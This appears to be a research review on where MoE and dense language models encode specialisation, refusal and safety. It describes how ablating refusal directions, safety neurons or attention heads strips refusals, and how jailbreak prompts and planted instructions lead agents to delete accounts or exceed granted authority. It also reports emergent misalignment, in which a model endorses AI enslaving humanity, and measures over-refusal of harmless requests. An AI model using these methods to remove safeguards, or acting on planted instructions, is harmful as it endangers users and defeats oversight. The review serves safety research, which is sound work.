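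In each layer, researchers found a "standing committee" of two to five experts that ranked among the most heavily used in over 80% of domains. In the layers reported in detail, the committee received between 30% and 70% of the routing weight. DeepSeek-V2-Lite had a committee even though its designers had added two shared experts that process every token, partly to handle work common to many domains. In the other two models, committee members responded to words like "the", "in", "which" and "suppose", while technical terms went to a varying set of other experts.

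Two features of the study's design probably make the experts look more general than they are. By default, Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded the routing only at the last token of each question, and exam questions in a fixed format may well end similarly whatever the subject. They also averaged over each domain, which hides experts that matter for only a few of its tokens. To test the committee's importance, they suppressed it in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. Accuracy fell from 39% to between 3% and 12% in the layers they highlight, and the model gave no answer to over a third of the questions. They did not compare this large effect with that of suppressing other experts, so it is hard to know how much of it is specific to the committee.

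Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, answer yes to the question in their title. They first estimated which tokens in a set of exam questions mattered most to the model's predictions, and called these domain-specific. Each expert's score was then

(how often the domain uses the expert) × (share of its tokens that are domain-specific − share that are common)

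If an expert handles 20% of the maths tokens and 70% of those are domain-specific, it would score 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.08. In each of ten models with 3.8 to 120 billion parameters, Do and colleagues tripled the routing weight of the expert with the highest maths score. Accuracy on maths questions rose in all ten, by 3% to 45%.

The consistency is impressive, but the paper reports no comparison with boosting a random expert, and its other results give some reason to want one. Boosting about 1% of the experts in GPT-OSS-120B raised its chemistry score from 50% to 79%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 80%. But a rival method that boosts experts associated with "thinking" in general raised it to 78%, so much of the gain may have little to do with chemistry. In the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, boosting the top five or ten biology experts lowered the biology score from 76% to about 73%, and boosting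 twenty raised it to 79%. This is odd if the highest-ranked experts hold the most biology knowledge.

Herbst and colleagues think that neither subjects nor tokens are the right size of category for describing what experts specialise in. They began with individual neurons, training simple classifiers called *probes* to detect 58 concepts, including parts of speech, pieces of code and kinds of text, in 12 models. In MoE models, one neuron was often nearly enough to detect a concept. In dense models it usually took several, and the gap was wider for MoE models that used a smaller fraction of their experts per token. The task was easier in MoE models, because the probes only had to classify tokens that the router had already sent to the expert. Still, the result suggests that an expert's neurons each mix fewer concepts than those of a dense layer, which makes it more reasonable to describe the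 expert as a whole.

They then used a language model to label hundreds of experts. For each expert, the model read 20 passages in which the expert had made its largest contributions, and wrote a one-sentence label. A second language model used the label to distinguish passages where the expert was active from those where it was not. Most labels scored above 0.8 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms.

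The labels are narrow. In OLMoE, one expert closes brackets in LaTeX (a typesetting language), and another completes abbreviations from the rules of Dungeons & Dragons. In Qwen3, one deals with Iranian provinces, counties and districts. A few come close to covering a subject, such as an OLMoE expert for patents and legal documents, but Herbst and colleagues call most of them fine-grained task experts. They also measured specialisation without human labels, by grouping OLMoE's vocabulary into anywhere from 10 to 5,000 clusters and checking how far each expert favoured some clusters over others. In late layers, the experts looked far more specialised with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which fits the narrow labels.

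### Routing follows the hidden state

Researchers also call a token's vector in the residual stream its *hidden state*. Because the router's scores are simply P times this vector, two tokens with similar hidden states must get similar scores:

‖Ph₁ − Ph₂‖ ≤ ‖P‖ · ‖h₁ − h₂‖

Here ‖P‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove a tighter version of this bound and check it in five models. The reverse does not hold, because tokens with very different hidden states sometimes get similar scores. Wang and colleagues conclude that specialisation comes from how the model organises its hidden states, and that the routing mechanism itself adds little.

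This helps explain several earlier findings. In the first layer, a hidden state contains little besides the token's identity, so we should expect routing by token there. Attention then mixes in the context. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave GPT-OSS-20B the word "apple" in an everyday text and in a text about coding. The two uses shared most of their experts in the first layer and fewer in later ones. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick attribute the different result in *OpenMoE* to insufficient training. They also suggest that the standing committee reflects what all the hidden states have in common, such as the syntax of exam questions.

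The paper's other results suggest that routing is hard to interpret. When different models solved the same maths problem, their expert patterns overlapped by about 60%, no more than for unrelated problems. The experts that processed a prompt did not predict which ones would run while the model wrote its answer. In deep layers, prompts on unrelated subjects sometimes activated almost the same set of experts, and the experts that were idle during the prompt became important once the answer began.

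That last finding matters for anyone who tests a model on short prompts. The word "myth" in the paper's title overstates the result if it means that experts have no functions. The bound concerns which tokens an expert receives. It doesn't limit how differently two experts can transform their tokens, because each expert has its own weights.

### Specialised neurons in mixed experts

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for specialisation among the neurons inside the experts. They score each neuron by how much it adds to the layer's output over a body of text:

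I = √( Σ (p·a)² ) · ‖w‖

For each token, a is the neuron's activation and p is the routing weight of its expert, which is zero if the router did not select that expert. The neuron's output vector is w, and ‖w‖ is its length. Suppose a neuron has activations of 6 and 5 on two tokens, with routing weights of 0.5 and 0.8, and its output vector has length 2. The products are 3 and 4, the square root of 9 + 16 is 5, and multiplying by the length gives a score of 10. A neuron that fires strongly in an expert with a tiny routing weight gets a low score because it contributes little to the output.

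Zhou and colleagues applied this to six models, including OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They collected chat, maths, medical and Chinese texts, each in two formats (free text and multiple choice), and code as free text. They split each of these nine groups of 128 documents in half, and for each half they selected the top 6.25% of neurons in every layer. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, where a layer has 128 experts with 768 neurons each, that is 6,144 of 98,304 neurons.

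The two halves of a group shared 58–74% of their selected neurons, depending on the model, while two different groups shared 15–24%. Random selection would give about 6%. Format made a surprisingly large difference, with free text and multiple-choice questions on the same subject sharing only about 35% of their neurons over several selection sizes. The gap between subjects was just as clear when Zhou and colleagues compared only texts in the same format, so differences of format don't explain the main result.

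Different subjects must use different neurons even inside the experts that they share, because the router can't produce this pattern just by sending medical text to different experts than maths. Zhou and colleagues calculated how much overlap there could be if the neurons in each expert kept the same ranking for every subject. Given how many selected neurons came from each expert, two groups could share between 29% and 49% of them. The real overlap was well below that in every model.

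The other obvious explanation is that the selected neurons might only be responding to vocabulary, such as "dose" and "patient" in medical texts. Zhou and colleagues therefore recomputed the scores using only the tokens that occurred in both halves of all nine groups. Only 6 to 11 distinct tokens did, depending on the model, but they filled 9–16% of all positions in the texts.

| Model | Same group, all tokens | Different groups, all tokens | Same group, shared tokens | Different groups, shared tokens |
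|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66% | 16% | 72% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66% | 20% | 73% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66% | 19% | 73% | 30% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 70% | 19% | 75% | 33% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 58% | 15% | 74% | 36% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 74% | 24% | 86% | 48% |

Different groups shared more neurons when the tokens were the same, so token identity accounts for part of the pattern, especially in OLMoE. But 74–91% of the gap between same-group and different-group overlap remained. The models used different neurons for the same few tokens in a medical text than in code. The control included too few tokens to show much about rarer words, but it rules out the idea that the neurons respond only to vocabulary.

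These neurons are concentrated in some of the experts, but each group's neurons are not confined to a separate set. Zhou and colleagues looked for experts with more than their share of the neurons that only one group had selected. In a typical layer, 13–23% of the experts were enriched for a given group, and together they held 66–83% of its exclusive neurons. The router also tended to send them that group's tokens. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the enriched experts received 40% of their own group's routing selections and, on average, 14% of any other group's. The difference was slight in Qwen1.5-MoE, where the figures were 27% and 23%.

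In this picture, an expert might contain many neurons for medicine, some for chat and a few for code. The router will send it medical tokens more often than other tokens, but not exclusively. Someone who counts which experts medical text uses will therefore find a preference for certain experts and conclude that they specialise by subject, while someone who lists the experts that every subject uses will find a large overlap and conclude that they don't. Both counts can be right, because neither shows which neurons within an expert process a token after it arrives. The part that depends on token identity is also present, in the neurons that several subjects share.

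This is harder to reconcile with the labels that Herbst and colleagues found. A label like "closes brackets in LaTeX" suggests that an expert has a single function. The method may explain the difference, since the language model that wrote the labels was given only the 20 passages where each expert contributed most. If an expert had one strong speciality and several weaker ones, its label could easily describe only the strong one.

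Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the models depend on these neurons. They switched off the top 10% for one group at a time and ran the model on that group's tasks. Switching off the code neurons cut scores on two programming tests to at most 0.4% in all six models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had scored 87% and 88%. Switching off either set of maths neurons cut scores on school maths problems to about 1% or less. Switching off a random 10% of neurons never lowered the score on any task by more than 16 points.

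So the model needs these neurons to write working programs, but they form a functional module only if removing them also leaves its other abilities largely intact. Zhou and colleagues did not test the model without its code neurons on medicine or chat, so it could have lost only its ability to program or its ability to write anything coherent. Some selectivity seems likely because the sets of neurons overlap only partly, but nobody has measured it here.

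They found that removing the medical neurons from Qwen1.5-MoE raised its score on a set of medical questions from 15% to as much as 46%. The original model had answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions, and removing the neurons happened to make it do so less often. Shifts like this can make test scores misleading, and they could account for some of the gains that Do and colleagues got by boosting single experts.

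### What an expert's label tells an auditor

A good label is a hypothesis about when an expert matters. It narrows the search from thousands of experts to a few and helps an auditor choose what to test next. But it can easily mislead an auditor who treats it as a description of everything the expert does.

An expert selected by the router may still have almost no effect, because its output can be close to zero. Overlooking this is the most common mistake. Herbst and colleagues therefore measure the length of what the expert adds to the residual stream, gᵢ‖Eᵢ(x)‖, which is the routing weight times the length of the expert's output. An expert with a weight of 0.7 and an output of length 0.1 adds 0.07. One with a weight of 0.3 and an output of length 5 adds 1.5, over twenty times as much, although the router ranked it lower.

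An expert that makes a large contribution may still not affect the answer in the way its label suggests. To test this, Herbst and colleagues picked 30 labelled experts in OLMoE and generated 20 sentences for each from its label alone. For example, an expert that completes common idioms should help the model finish "the elephant in the" with "room". They estimated how much each expert in the layer directly raised the score of the expected word. In most cases the labelled expert ranked first, or at least in the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it out 80% of the time.

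This is decent evidence that the labels describe real specialisations. But the method measures only an expert's direct effect on the prediction of the next word. It misses any effect the expert has through later layers, and it cannot show what would happen if the expert were removed. Ablation can show that, and Herbst and colleagues recommend ablations and tests on unusual inputs before anyone relies on a label. They also warn against using interpretability alone as a guarantee of safety.

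Labels can also go out of date. During OLMoE's initial training, the ranking of its experts by importance changed little from one saved version to the next, with a typical rank correlation of 0.99 (1 would mean no change in the order). For neurons the figure was 0.94, and the small changes added up until the correlation between the first and last versions of that training was 0.34. Zhou and colleagues found many steps at which routing hardly changed while the neurons inside the experts reorganised. After initial training, most of the remaining change came when developers first fine-tuned the model on example conversations, and later stages barely affected the ranking. An auditor who labels the experts before that first fine-tuning should check the labels again afterwards, and should not take stable routing as proof that nothing has changed.

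Hazardous knowledge is awkward to remove when experts handle a mix of subjects. If a dangerous speciality were distributed like the subjects in Qwen3-30B-A3B, deleting every expert enriched for it would leave about a sixth of its exclusive neurons in place. It would also remove experts that receive, on average, 14% of the routing selections for another subject. Deleting individual neurons would be more precise, but without tests on other subjects it is unclear how much more. Developers who want to keep a subject within its own experts will probably have to train the model that way, as a method called EMO does.

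Refusal and values are further from what these studies measured. The experts' labels describe kinds of text, and a refusal consists of ordinary text. An expert labelled "apologetic phrases" might be active whenever a model declines a request, and also whenever it drafts a letter apologising for a late delivery. An auditor could not tell from the label whether the expert helps decide whether to refuse or only supplies the words afterwards. A study of how harmful requests affect routing would have to separate these two roles.

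## Is refusal handled by a small part of the network?

*RASET* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in MoE models trained to refuse harmful requests, routing appears to depend much more on a request's topic than on its harmfulness, though a few experts matter disproportionately for refusal. Most research on refusal has used dense models, which have no router. In these models, researchers look for the directions, neurons or attention heads that refusal depends on, and they have found surprisingly few. Other experiments have found no separate safety part. Both results can be right, because producing a refusal is a much simpler task than deciding when to refuse.

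### Small parts that refusal depends on

The best-known result comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which finds that one direction in the residual stream of each chat model it covers is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but suppressing the direction made them refuse far less often and give unsafe answers. They also refused harmless requests when the direction was added. The residual stream of a small language model has about 2,000 dimensions, so one direction is around 0.05% of the space. According to the summary of this research in Labunets (2026), *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, models seem to keep most of their other abilities when the direction is suppressed.

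A single direction now looks like too simple an account of refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found a cone of directions, any of which can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those made on safety grounds, because the model lacks some ability, or because the request is too vague. Each kind had its own direction, and the safety-related directions resembled each other more than they resembled the rest. Yet steering a model along any of them, which means adding the direction to its activations while it runs, had much the same effect of making it refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. Suppressing a direction left other components of refusal in place. To explain these results, the paper proposes that all refusals share a core, and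 that features specific to each kind shape how the model words them.

Other researchers have looked for *safety neurons*. Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, studied models that accept images as well as text. They looked for feed-forward neurons that mattered for harmful requests but not for ordinary ones, and kept at most 3% of those in each layer. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, ran a similar search in the attention sublayers of text models. Both teams then switched off the safety neurons and, as a control, an equal number of random ones. The table shows the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer, averaged over several languages.

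| Model and test | Intact | Random neurons off | Safety neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, danger mainly in the image | 31% | 26% | 51% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, danger mainly in the text | 20% | 21% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | 16% | 15% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench-x | 30% | 32% | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 20% | 23% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | 31% | 34% | 67% |

Disabling the safety neurons multiplied the share of unsafe answers by between 1.7 and 3, while random damage made little difference. Shi and colleagues also measured general ability, so their result is more informative. With its safety neurons off, the model scored 69.2% on school maths in several languages, the same as with random neurons off and slightly above the intact model's 67.7%. Its score on a test of image understanding fell from 66.6 to 66.1. By the functional test, these neurons come close to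 being a module, because disabling them removes much of one function and spares the two others they measured. A double dissociation would also require damage elsewhere that impairs maths but spares refusals.

Zhang and colleagues treat the neurons that other languages share with English, fewer than 0.3% of the total, as a bottleneck through which safety training in English reaches those languages. But switching off only the shared neurons raised the share of unsafe answers in the other languages by 6 to 12 percentage points, while switching off the full sets raised it by 26 to 37 points. The two averages cover slightly different languages, but the gap is large enough to suggest that much of a model's refusal in a language such as Bengali depends on neurons that its English refusals do not use. This resembles the duplicated addition that Csordás and colleagues found in toy networks.

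Experiments on attention heads give a similar result, but with weaker controls. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) switched off 50 of Llama-3's 1,024 heads and found that it answered harmful requests it had previously refused. In Llama-2, some heads ranked among the most important for all 50 test requests, and most of the important heads were in the middle and upper layers. Prompts designed to get past the model's refusals also reduced what these heads contributed. But the main experiment has no comparison with switching off 50 random heads, and switching off more heads clearly harmed more than refusal. With about 200 off, the models' answers became very short or incoherent. One model, Qwen, began 46% of its replies by apologising that it did not understand the request. A test only for harmful content would score those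 replies as safe.

### Looking for a safety subspace in the weights

If safety had its own region, training that affects safety should change that region, and training on something unrelated should leave it mostly unchanged. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah et al., 2025) tested this on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

They began with the difference that safety training makes. A developer turns a *base* model, which only predicts text, into an *aligned* one through further training. For each weight matrix, Ponkshe and colleagues subtracted the base version from the aligned version:

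Δ = W(aligned) − W(base)

They then used singular value decomposition, a standard piece of linear algebra, to write Δ as a sum of simple pieces:

Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece changes the matrix's output along a single direction u, by an amount that depends on σ, and the pieces are ordered from largest to smallest. The directions u₁ to uₖ of the k largest pieces span the candidate safety subspace. Alignment training teaches a model much besides safety, such as how to follow instructions, so Ponkshe and colleagues built a second version of the subspace from base models they had trained only on safe answers.

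Next they trained the models further, on 20,000 maths problems or on 4,000 examples of harmful answers. Any such training produces its own change in the weights, T. *Projection* splits this change into a part inside the candidate subspace and a part outside it:

T = PT + (I − P)T

where P = UUᵀ and the columns of U are the k chosen directions. The researchers could now add only one of the parts to the model and see how it behaved. They also measured the share of the change's *energy*, or squared length, that lay inside. For instance, a change that moves 3 units along a candidate direction and 4 units at right angles to it has a total length of 5, and 9/25, or 36%, of its energy is inside.

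Whether the model was trained on maths or on harmful answers, the share of the training's energy inside the subspace grew in proportion to the number of directions, and random subspaces of the same size captured just as much. If the subspace were specific to safety, the harmful training should have put an unusually large share of its energy there.

The leading directions did have stronger effects on behaviour. When Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of the maths training inside the candidate subspace, the models became better at maths than when they kept a random part with the same energy. Doing the same with the harmful training made the models more harmful. Their explanation is that a small change to the weights in these directions has a large effect on the output. Safety training, like any other training, uses them because they are effective.

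Ponkshe and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5 1.5B on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful answers. Before this training, the model solved 47% of a set of school maths problems and scored 1.55 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. The full change from training raised these scores to 60% and 2.16. Keeping the leading half of the possible directions gave 55% and 1.80, while keeping a random half gave 52% and 1.68. The leading directions therefore increased both usefulness and harmfulness slightly more than random ones did. The largest Qwen model fits this pattern less well. With a quarter of the directions kept, its maths score was 75% whether they were leading or random, but its harmfulness score was 1.56 with the leading directions and about 1.40 with random ones. That small difference could be noise, or the leading directions could have slightly more to do with safety than with maths.

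Some proposed defences try to filter out harm by removing the part of a new change that lies inside the safety subspace. Ponkshe and colleagues tried this on the mixed training too. Removing the leading directions lowered harmfulness about as fast as removing random ones, and it erased more of the gain in maths.

A safety subspace might still lie outside the leading directions, so Ponkshe and colleagues compared the dominant directions of different training runs. The change from harmful training overlapped most with the change from maths training, and in models trained only on safe answers, so did the change from safety training. One would have expected the safety and harmful changes to overlap most with each other, because they push the same behaviour in opposite ways. In the activations, two sets of harmful prompts likewise did not consistently share more directions with each other than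 with maths prompts.

This is good evidence that subtracting one set of weights from another cannot cut safety out of these models. It is weaker evidence against a small refusal mechanism, because the overlap score averages over all the dominant directions. If two changes each have 500 of these, one direction they share perfectly adds only 1/500, or 0.002, to a score that runs from 0 to 1, so a single refusal direction could easily exist without noticeably affecting the comparison. The activation measurements also came from the last generated token, whereas studies of the refusal direction measure activations where the answer begins.

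### A switch and a judgement

A small part of a network may be necessary for refusing without containing the judgement that a request is harmful. Similarly, removing a car's brake pedal would show that the driver needs it to stop in the ordinary way, but not how the driver recognises a child in the road. Judging whether a request is harmful requires knowledge of chemistry, law and what people do with information. The network also uses this knowledge for ordinary answers, so it would be surprising if the judgement had a subspace to itself.

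Support for this division comes from experiments that separate recognising harm from refusing. *Minionese* describes a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues, who found a direction for harmfulness at the request's tokens and a different direction for refusal at the tokens just after it. Intervening on one direction did not have the same effect as intervening on the other. When a trick prompt suppressed a model's refusal, its activations could still represent the request as harmful. This agrees with the separation that *Decided Upstream, Written Late* found.

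The refusal switch does not seem to be specific to harm. A model may also decline because it cannot know the answer, for example when someone asks for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 groups of four questions on matching topics. Each group had one question that the model should decline because it cannot know the answer, one that it should decline for safety, and an answerable, harmless version of each. They subtracted the activations for each answerable version from those for its partner, which gave one direction for each kind of refusal.

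In six models from three families, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar, which is an angle of about 37 to 46 degrees. Two random directions in a space this large are almost always close to 90 degrees apart. Son and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell refused questions from answerable ones. A classifier trained on the safety questions was right 80–86% of the time on the ignorance questions. One trained on the ignorance questions was right only 58–63% of the time on the safety questions, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Much of what separates a safety refusal from an ordinary answer is therefore shared with other refusals.

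The two kinds of refusal separated sharply only in the last layers. The shared direction made words such as "sorry" more likely and "sure" less likely, while the difference between the two directions distinguished legal and privacy terms from words about what information is available. Son and colleagues call this *commit-then-specify*, because the model first commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds. But a model that refuses for safety must have represented the danger in some form before it committed, so the features in the last layers probably supply the wording of the explanation more than the reason for refusing.

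Safety neurons may do more than trigger refusal. When Shi and colleagues trained those neurons to make a model safer, it still answered 98% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, down from 100%. Adding the refusal direction is much less selective. The model may distinguish harmful from harmless requests partly in or just before these neurons, though after training it could also be relying on a judgement made elsewhere.

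Testing the switch can therefore show an auditor that the model is able to refuse, but not that it will refuse the right requests, because that depends on everything that feeds into the switch.

### Why finding a part need not show where to change it

The part of a network that a function depends on is not always the best place to modify that function. In 2023 Hase and colleagues found that knowing the layer where a standard tracing method locates a fact is almost no help in choosing which layer to edit to change that fact.

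In *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (September 2026), Nguyen, Dras and Naseem traced refusal in three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters by copying activations from one run of a model into another run and recording which layers changed the outcome. They then tried to make the models safer by steering them towards refusal, and compared steering at the five layers picked out by the tracing with steering at the five where the refusal direction was largest relative to the other activity.

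Steering worked less well at the layers identified by tracing than at the other layers. In a version of Gemma-2-9B, steering at the traced layers cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded by 5.8 percentage points, compared with 18.8 points at the other layers. In a version of Qwen3-8B, the figures were 10.8 and 28.2. The traced layers came late in the network, where the model carries out a decision it has largely made already. Steering at earlier layers leaves more of the network to respond to the change, which may be why it works better.

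Training gives a second example. Switching off safety neurons had done far more damage than switching off random ones, but training them was only slightly more effective than training random ones. When Shi and colleagues trained only the safety neurons, unsafe answers to requests with the danger in the image fell from 31% to 6.2%. When they trained an equal number of random neurons, the share fell to 7.7%. Where the danger was in the text, the results were 5.5% and 7.3%. These figures suggest that training almost any neurons would work nearly as well, although Shi and colleagues call theirs irreplaceable targets.

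Zhang and colleagues found a larger difference. On MultiJail, training the neurons they had identified cut unsafe answers in Qwen3-8B from 20% to 9%, while training random neurons hardly helped. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share fell from 31% to 2% with the identified neurons and to 13% with random ones. So the choice of which neurons to train sometimes matters a great deal. But an ablation only shows what the model uses now, and training can make neurons contribute to refusal that had no part in it before.

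### How training concentrates refusal

Refusal doesn't have to depend on a single direction. Labunets studied where this dependence comes from in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model whose developers have released versions from several stages of training. The base version rarely refused, and suppressing its supposed refusal direction made almost no difference. The model had a working refusal direction after the first round of fine-tuning on example answers.

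Those examples tend to begin in the same way, with phrases such as "I'm sorry". Labunets argues that this repetition is part of the cause. When a model trains on a refusal whose first token is r, the training signal pushes the final activation in the direction

w(r) − Σ p(t) w(t)

Here w(t) is the vector the model uses to score token t, and p(t) is the probability the model currently gives that token. The sum is an average over the whole vocabulary. If every refusal begins with "I", w(r) is the same each time, so thousands of examples on unrelated dangers all push the activations in the same direction, whereas varied openings push them in different directions.

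The *stable rank* of a set of vectors measures roughly how many directions they spread over. It is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest one squared. For the first tokens themselves, it reduces to

stable rank = 1 / (share of the most common first token)

The stable rank is 1 if all refusals share one opening, 16 if they are split evenly among 16 openings, and 2 if half share one opening, however varied the others are. The actual refusal activations in OLMo-2 had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3 across 60 prompts.

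To test the idea, Labunets taught the model to decline 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings for the refusals. Labunets trained each version until it refused at least 60% of the time, so that all versions started the test with similar refusal rates. With more varied openings, the refusals spread over more directions, and suppressing a single direction removed fewer of them. This change is unusually easy to make because it affects only the wording of the training examples. However, the evidence comes from one small model, and the test did not include suppressing several directions at once. Labunets thinks varied refusals are unlikely to be a complete defence.

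Huang and colleagues used a different method to spread refusal across attention heads. During training on harmful requests, they switched off a random half of the heads at each step so that the model could not rely on a few particular heads. They left all the heads on for ordinary requests. Lange and colleagues had found that dropout makes networks develop near-copies of their neurons, and Huang and colleagues wanted that kind of redundancy. After this training, unsafe answers increased much more gradually as the researchers switched off more heads.

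The models also resisted trick prompts better. Before the training, four kinds of attack succeeded 38% to 100% of the time against four chat models. Afterwards, attacks succeeded at most 4% of the time in 14 of the 16 combinations of attack and model, and 8% and 21% of the time in the other two, both with Qwen2-7B. Scores on seven tests of general ability mostly changed by less than two points, and the models refused about as many harmless requests as before. Some of the improvement could come from the additional examples, because the main comparison is with the original models, which had not had the extra safety training. However, the slower decline under ablation suggests that the dropout worked as Huang and colleagues intended.

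Nguyen and colleagues asked whether the method of safety training matters as well as the examples. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: imitating good answers, adding written reasoning about whether a request was safe, and learning to prefer the better of two answers. The data were similar but not identical, because the last method needs a rejected answer for every prompt.

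The table shows how the models behaved on 2,000 disguised harmful requests and 250 harmless requests that look dangerous.

| Model | Training | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Imitation | 48% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Imitation with reasoning | 45% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Preference pairs | 22% | 34% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Imitation | 44% | 36% |
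| Gemma-2-9B | Imitation with reasoning | 39% | 1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Preference pairs | 3% | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B | Imitation | 35% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | Imitation with reasoning | 37% | 24% |
| Qwen3-8B | Preference pairs | 19% | 32% |

The internal mechanisms also differed by training method. In all three models, the refusal directions from imitation and preference training were more similar to each other than to the direction from training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal signal peaked in the middle or later layers after imitation or preference training, but grew gradually through the network after training with reasoning.

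Refusal can be spread over many layers and still depend heavily on one component. In Llama, the version trained with reasoning depended heavily on a single feed-forward sublayer near the end. The version trained by imitation had one dominant attention head, which worked against refusal, and the version trained on preferences had no dominant component. In Gemma, all the components that Nguyen and colleagues examined had similar effects after imitation or preference training. An auditor would therefore have to map refusal separately for each model and training method.

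### Three aims that conflict

Nguyen and colleagues describe three properties that developers might want from refusal. *Distributed encoding* means that refusal does not depend on a few fragile components. *Separability* means that strengthening safety leaves other abilities alone, and *local correction* means that developers can repair a fault by editing one small part. None of the three training methods gave any of the models all three properties.

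Refusal was much more separable in some models than in others. Steering Llama towards refusal at increasing strengths cut the imitation version's score on a general knowledge test from 36% to 17% and then to zero. The same kind of steering left Gemma's scores almost unchanged. Qwen's scores held up when steering was applied at the layers identified by tracing, but collapsed at the layers where steering improved safety most.

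Steering a single head failed to correct the models in different ways. In the imitation version of Gemma, where many heads had similar effects, steering one of them hardly improved safety, apparently because the others compensated. In the preference version, steering one head made the model refuse more harmless requests. Strongly steering the dominant head in Llama's imitation version made the model repeat single words or echo the question, although this had seemed the easiest case to correct.

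The evidence doesn't show that a developer can have any two of the three, although Nguyen and colleagues suggest this by calling the problem a trilemma. The evidence covers three methods and three fairly small models, and in Llama even a concentrated mechanism was hard to correct. Huang and colleagues' dropout seems to distribute the encoding with little loss of other abilities, so those two aims probably don't conflict in general.

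Distributed encoding and local correction conflict more directly. If no small part of the network has much influence on refusal, editing a small part cannot improve refusal much. Distributed encoding conflicts with auditing a functional module for refusal in the same way. Concentrating refusal in a few components makes it easier for an auditor to test, but also easier for anyone else who holds the weights to remove. That may be an acceptable trade for a model whose weights stay secret. For a model that anybody can download, Huang and colleagues have the better argument for spreading refusal out, even though an auditor must then examine most of the network.

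## Are a model's broader values as concentrated as its refusals?

Even a complete map of refusal would leave out most of what makes a model safe, especially when the model works as an *agent*, using tools to send messages, move money or delete files. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that an agent's safety depends on the scope of its actions. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whoever asks for them, so a model can avoid the harm by withholding the text. But whether deleting an account is harmful depends on where the request came from. An administrator may want the account deleted, but if the request came from a web page that the agent happened to read, deleting it may be a disaster.

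Li and Zhao therefore set three conditions for a safe action a. It must do what the user wanted (competence), it must not follow instructions that an attacker planted (resistance), and it must stay within the authority that the user granted (restraint):

auth(a) ⊆ A

Here auth(a) is the authority that action a uses, and A is the authority granted. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy one folder. If the agent refuses, the user gets no help. If it uses a tool limited to that folder, it meets all three conditions. If it uses a tool with access to the whole account, it completes the task but fails on restraint. A test that only counts refusals would give the last two agents the same score.

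Training a model to refuse can make it less safe. Li and Zhao describe a model trained to reject planted instructions. It deleted a user's account in 78% of attacks that avoided the usual suspicious words, although the original model refused the example they give. Refusal and safety also differ in other tests. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused about equally often but acted safely at different rates, because an agent can also stay safe by asking a question, seeking confirmation or offering an alternative. According to *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026), agents may carry out harmful requests that the same model would refuse in a chat.

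Li and Zhao conclude that training cannot make an agent's actions safe, because the model has no access to what authority the user granted, and that a separate mechanism has to check each action. The check sounds sensible, but the claim about training goes too far. A developer can describe the user's authority in the model's instructions, and training can presumably make a model more inclined to choose the narrower tool or to ask when it is unsure, an inclination much closer to a value than to a refusal.

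### Bad training in one area spreads to others

Teaching a model to behave badly in one subject can change its behaviour in others, which would not happen if it kept separate values for each subject. Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of their article (2026). It also gave violent advice and suggested that AI should enslave humanity, in reply to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this broader misbehaviour *emergent misalignment*.

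The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions selected by Betley and colleagues, but only 6% on 48 questions the group had fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the selected questions. When the researchers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the broad effect disappeared. The apparent intention behind the code therefore seems to be what spreads.

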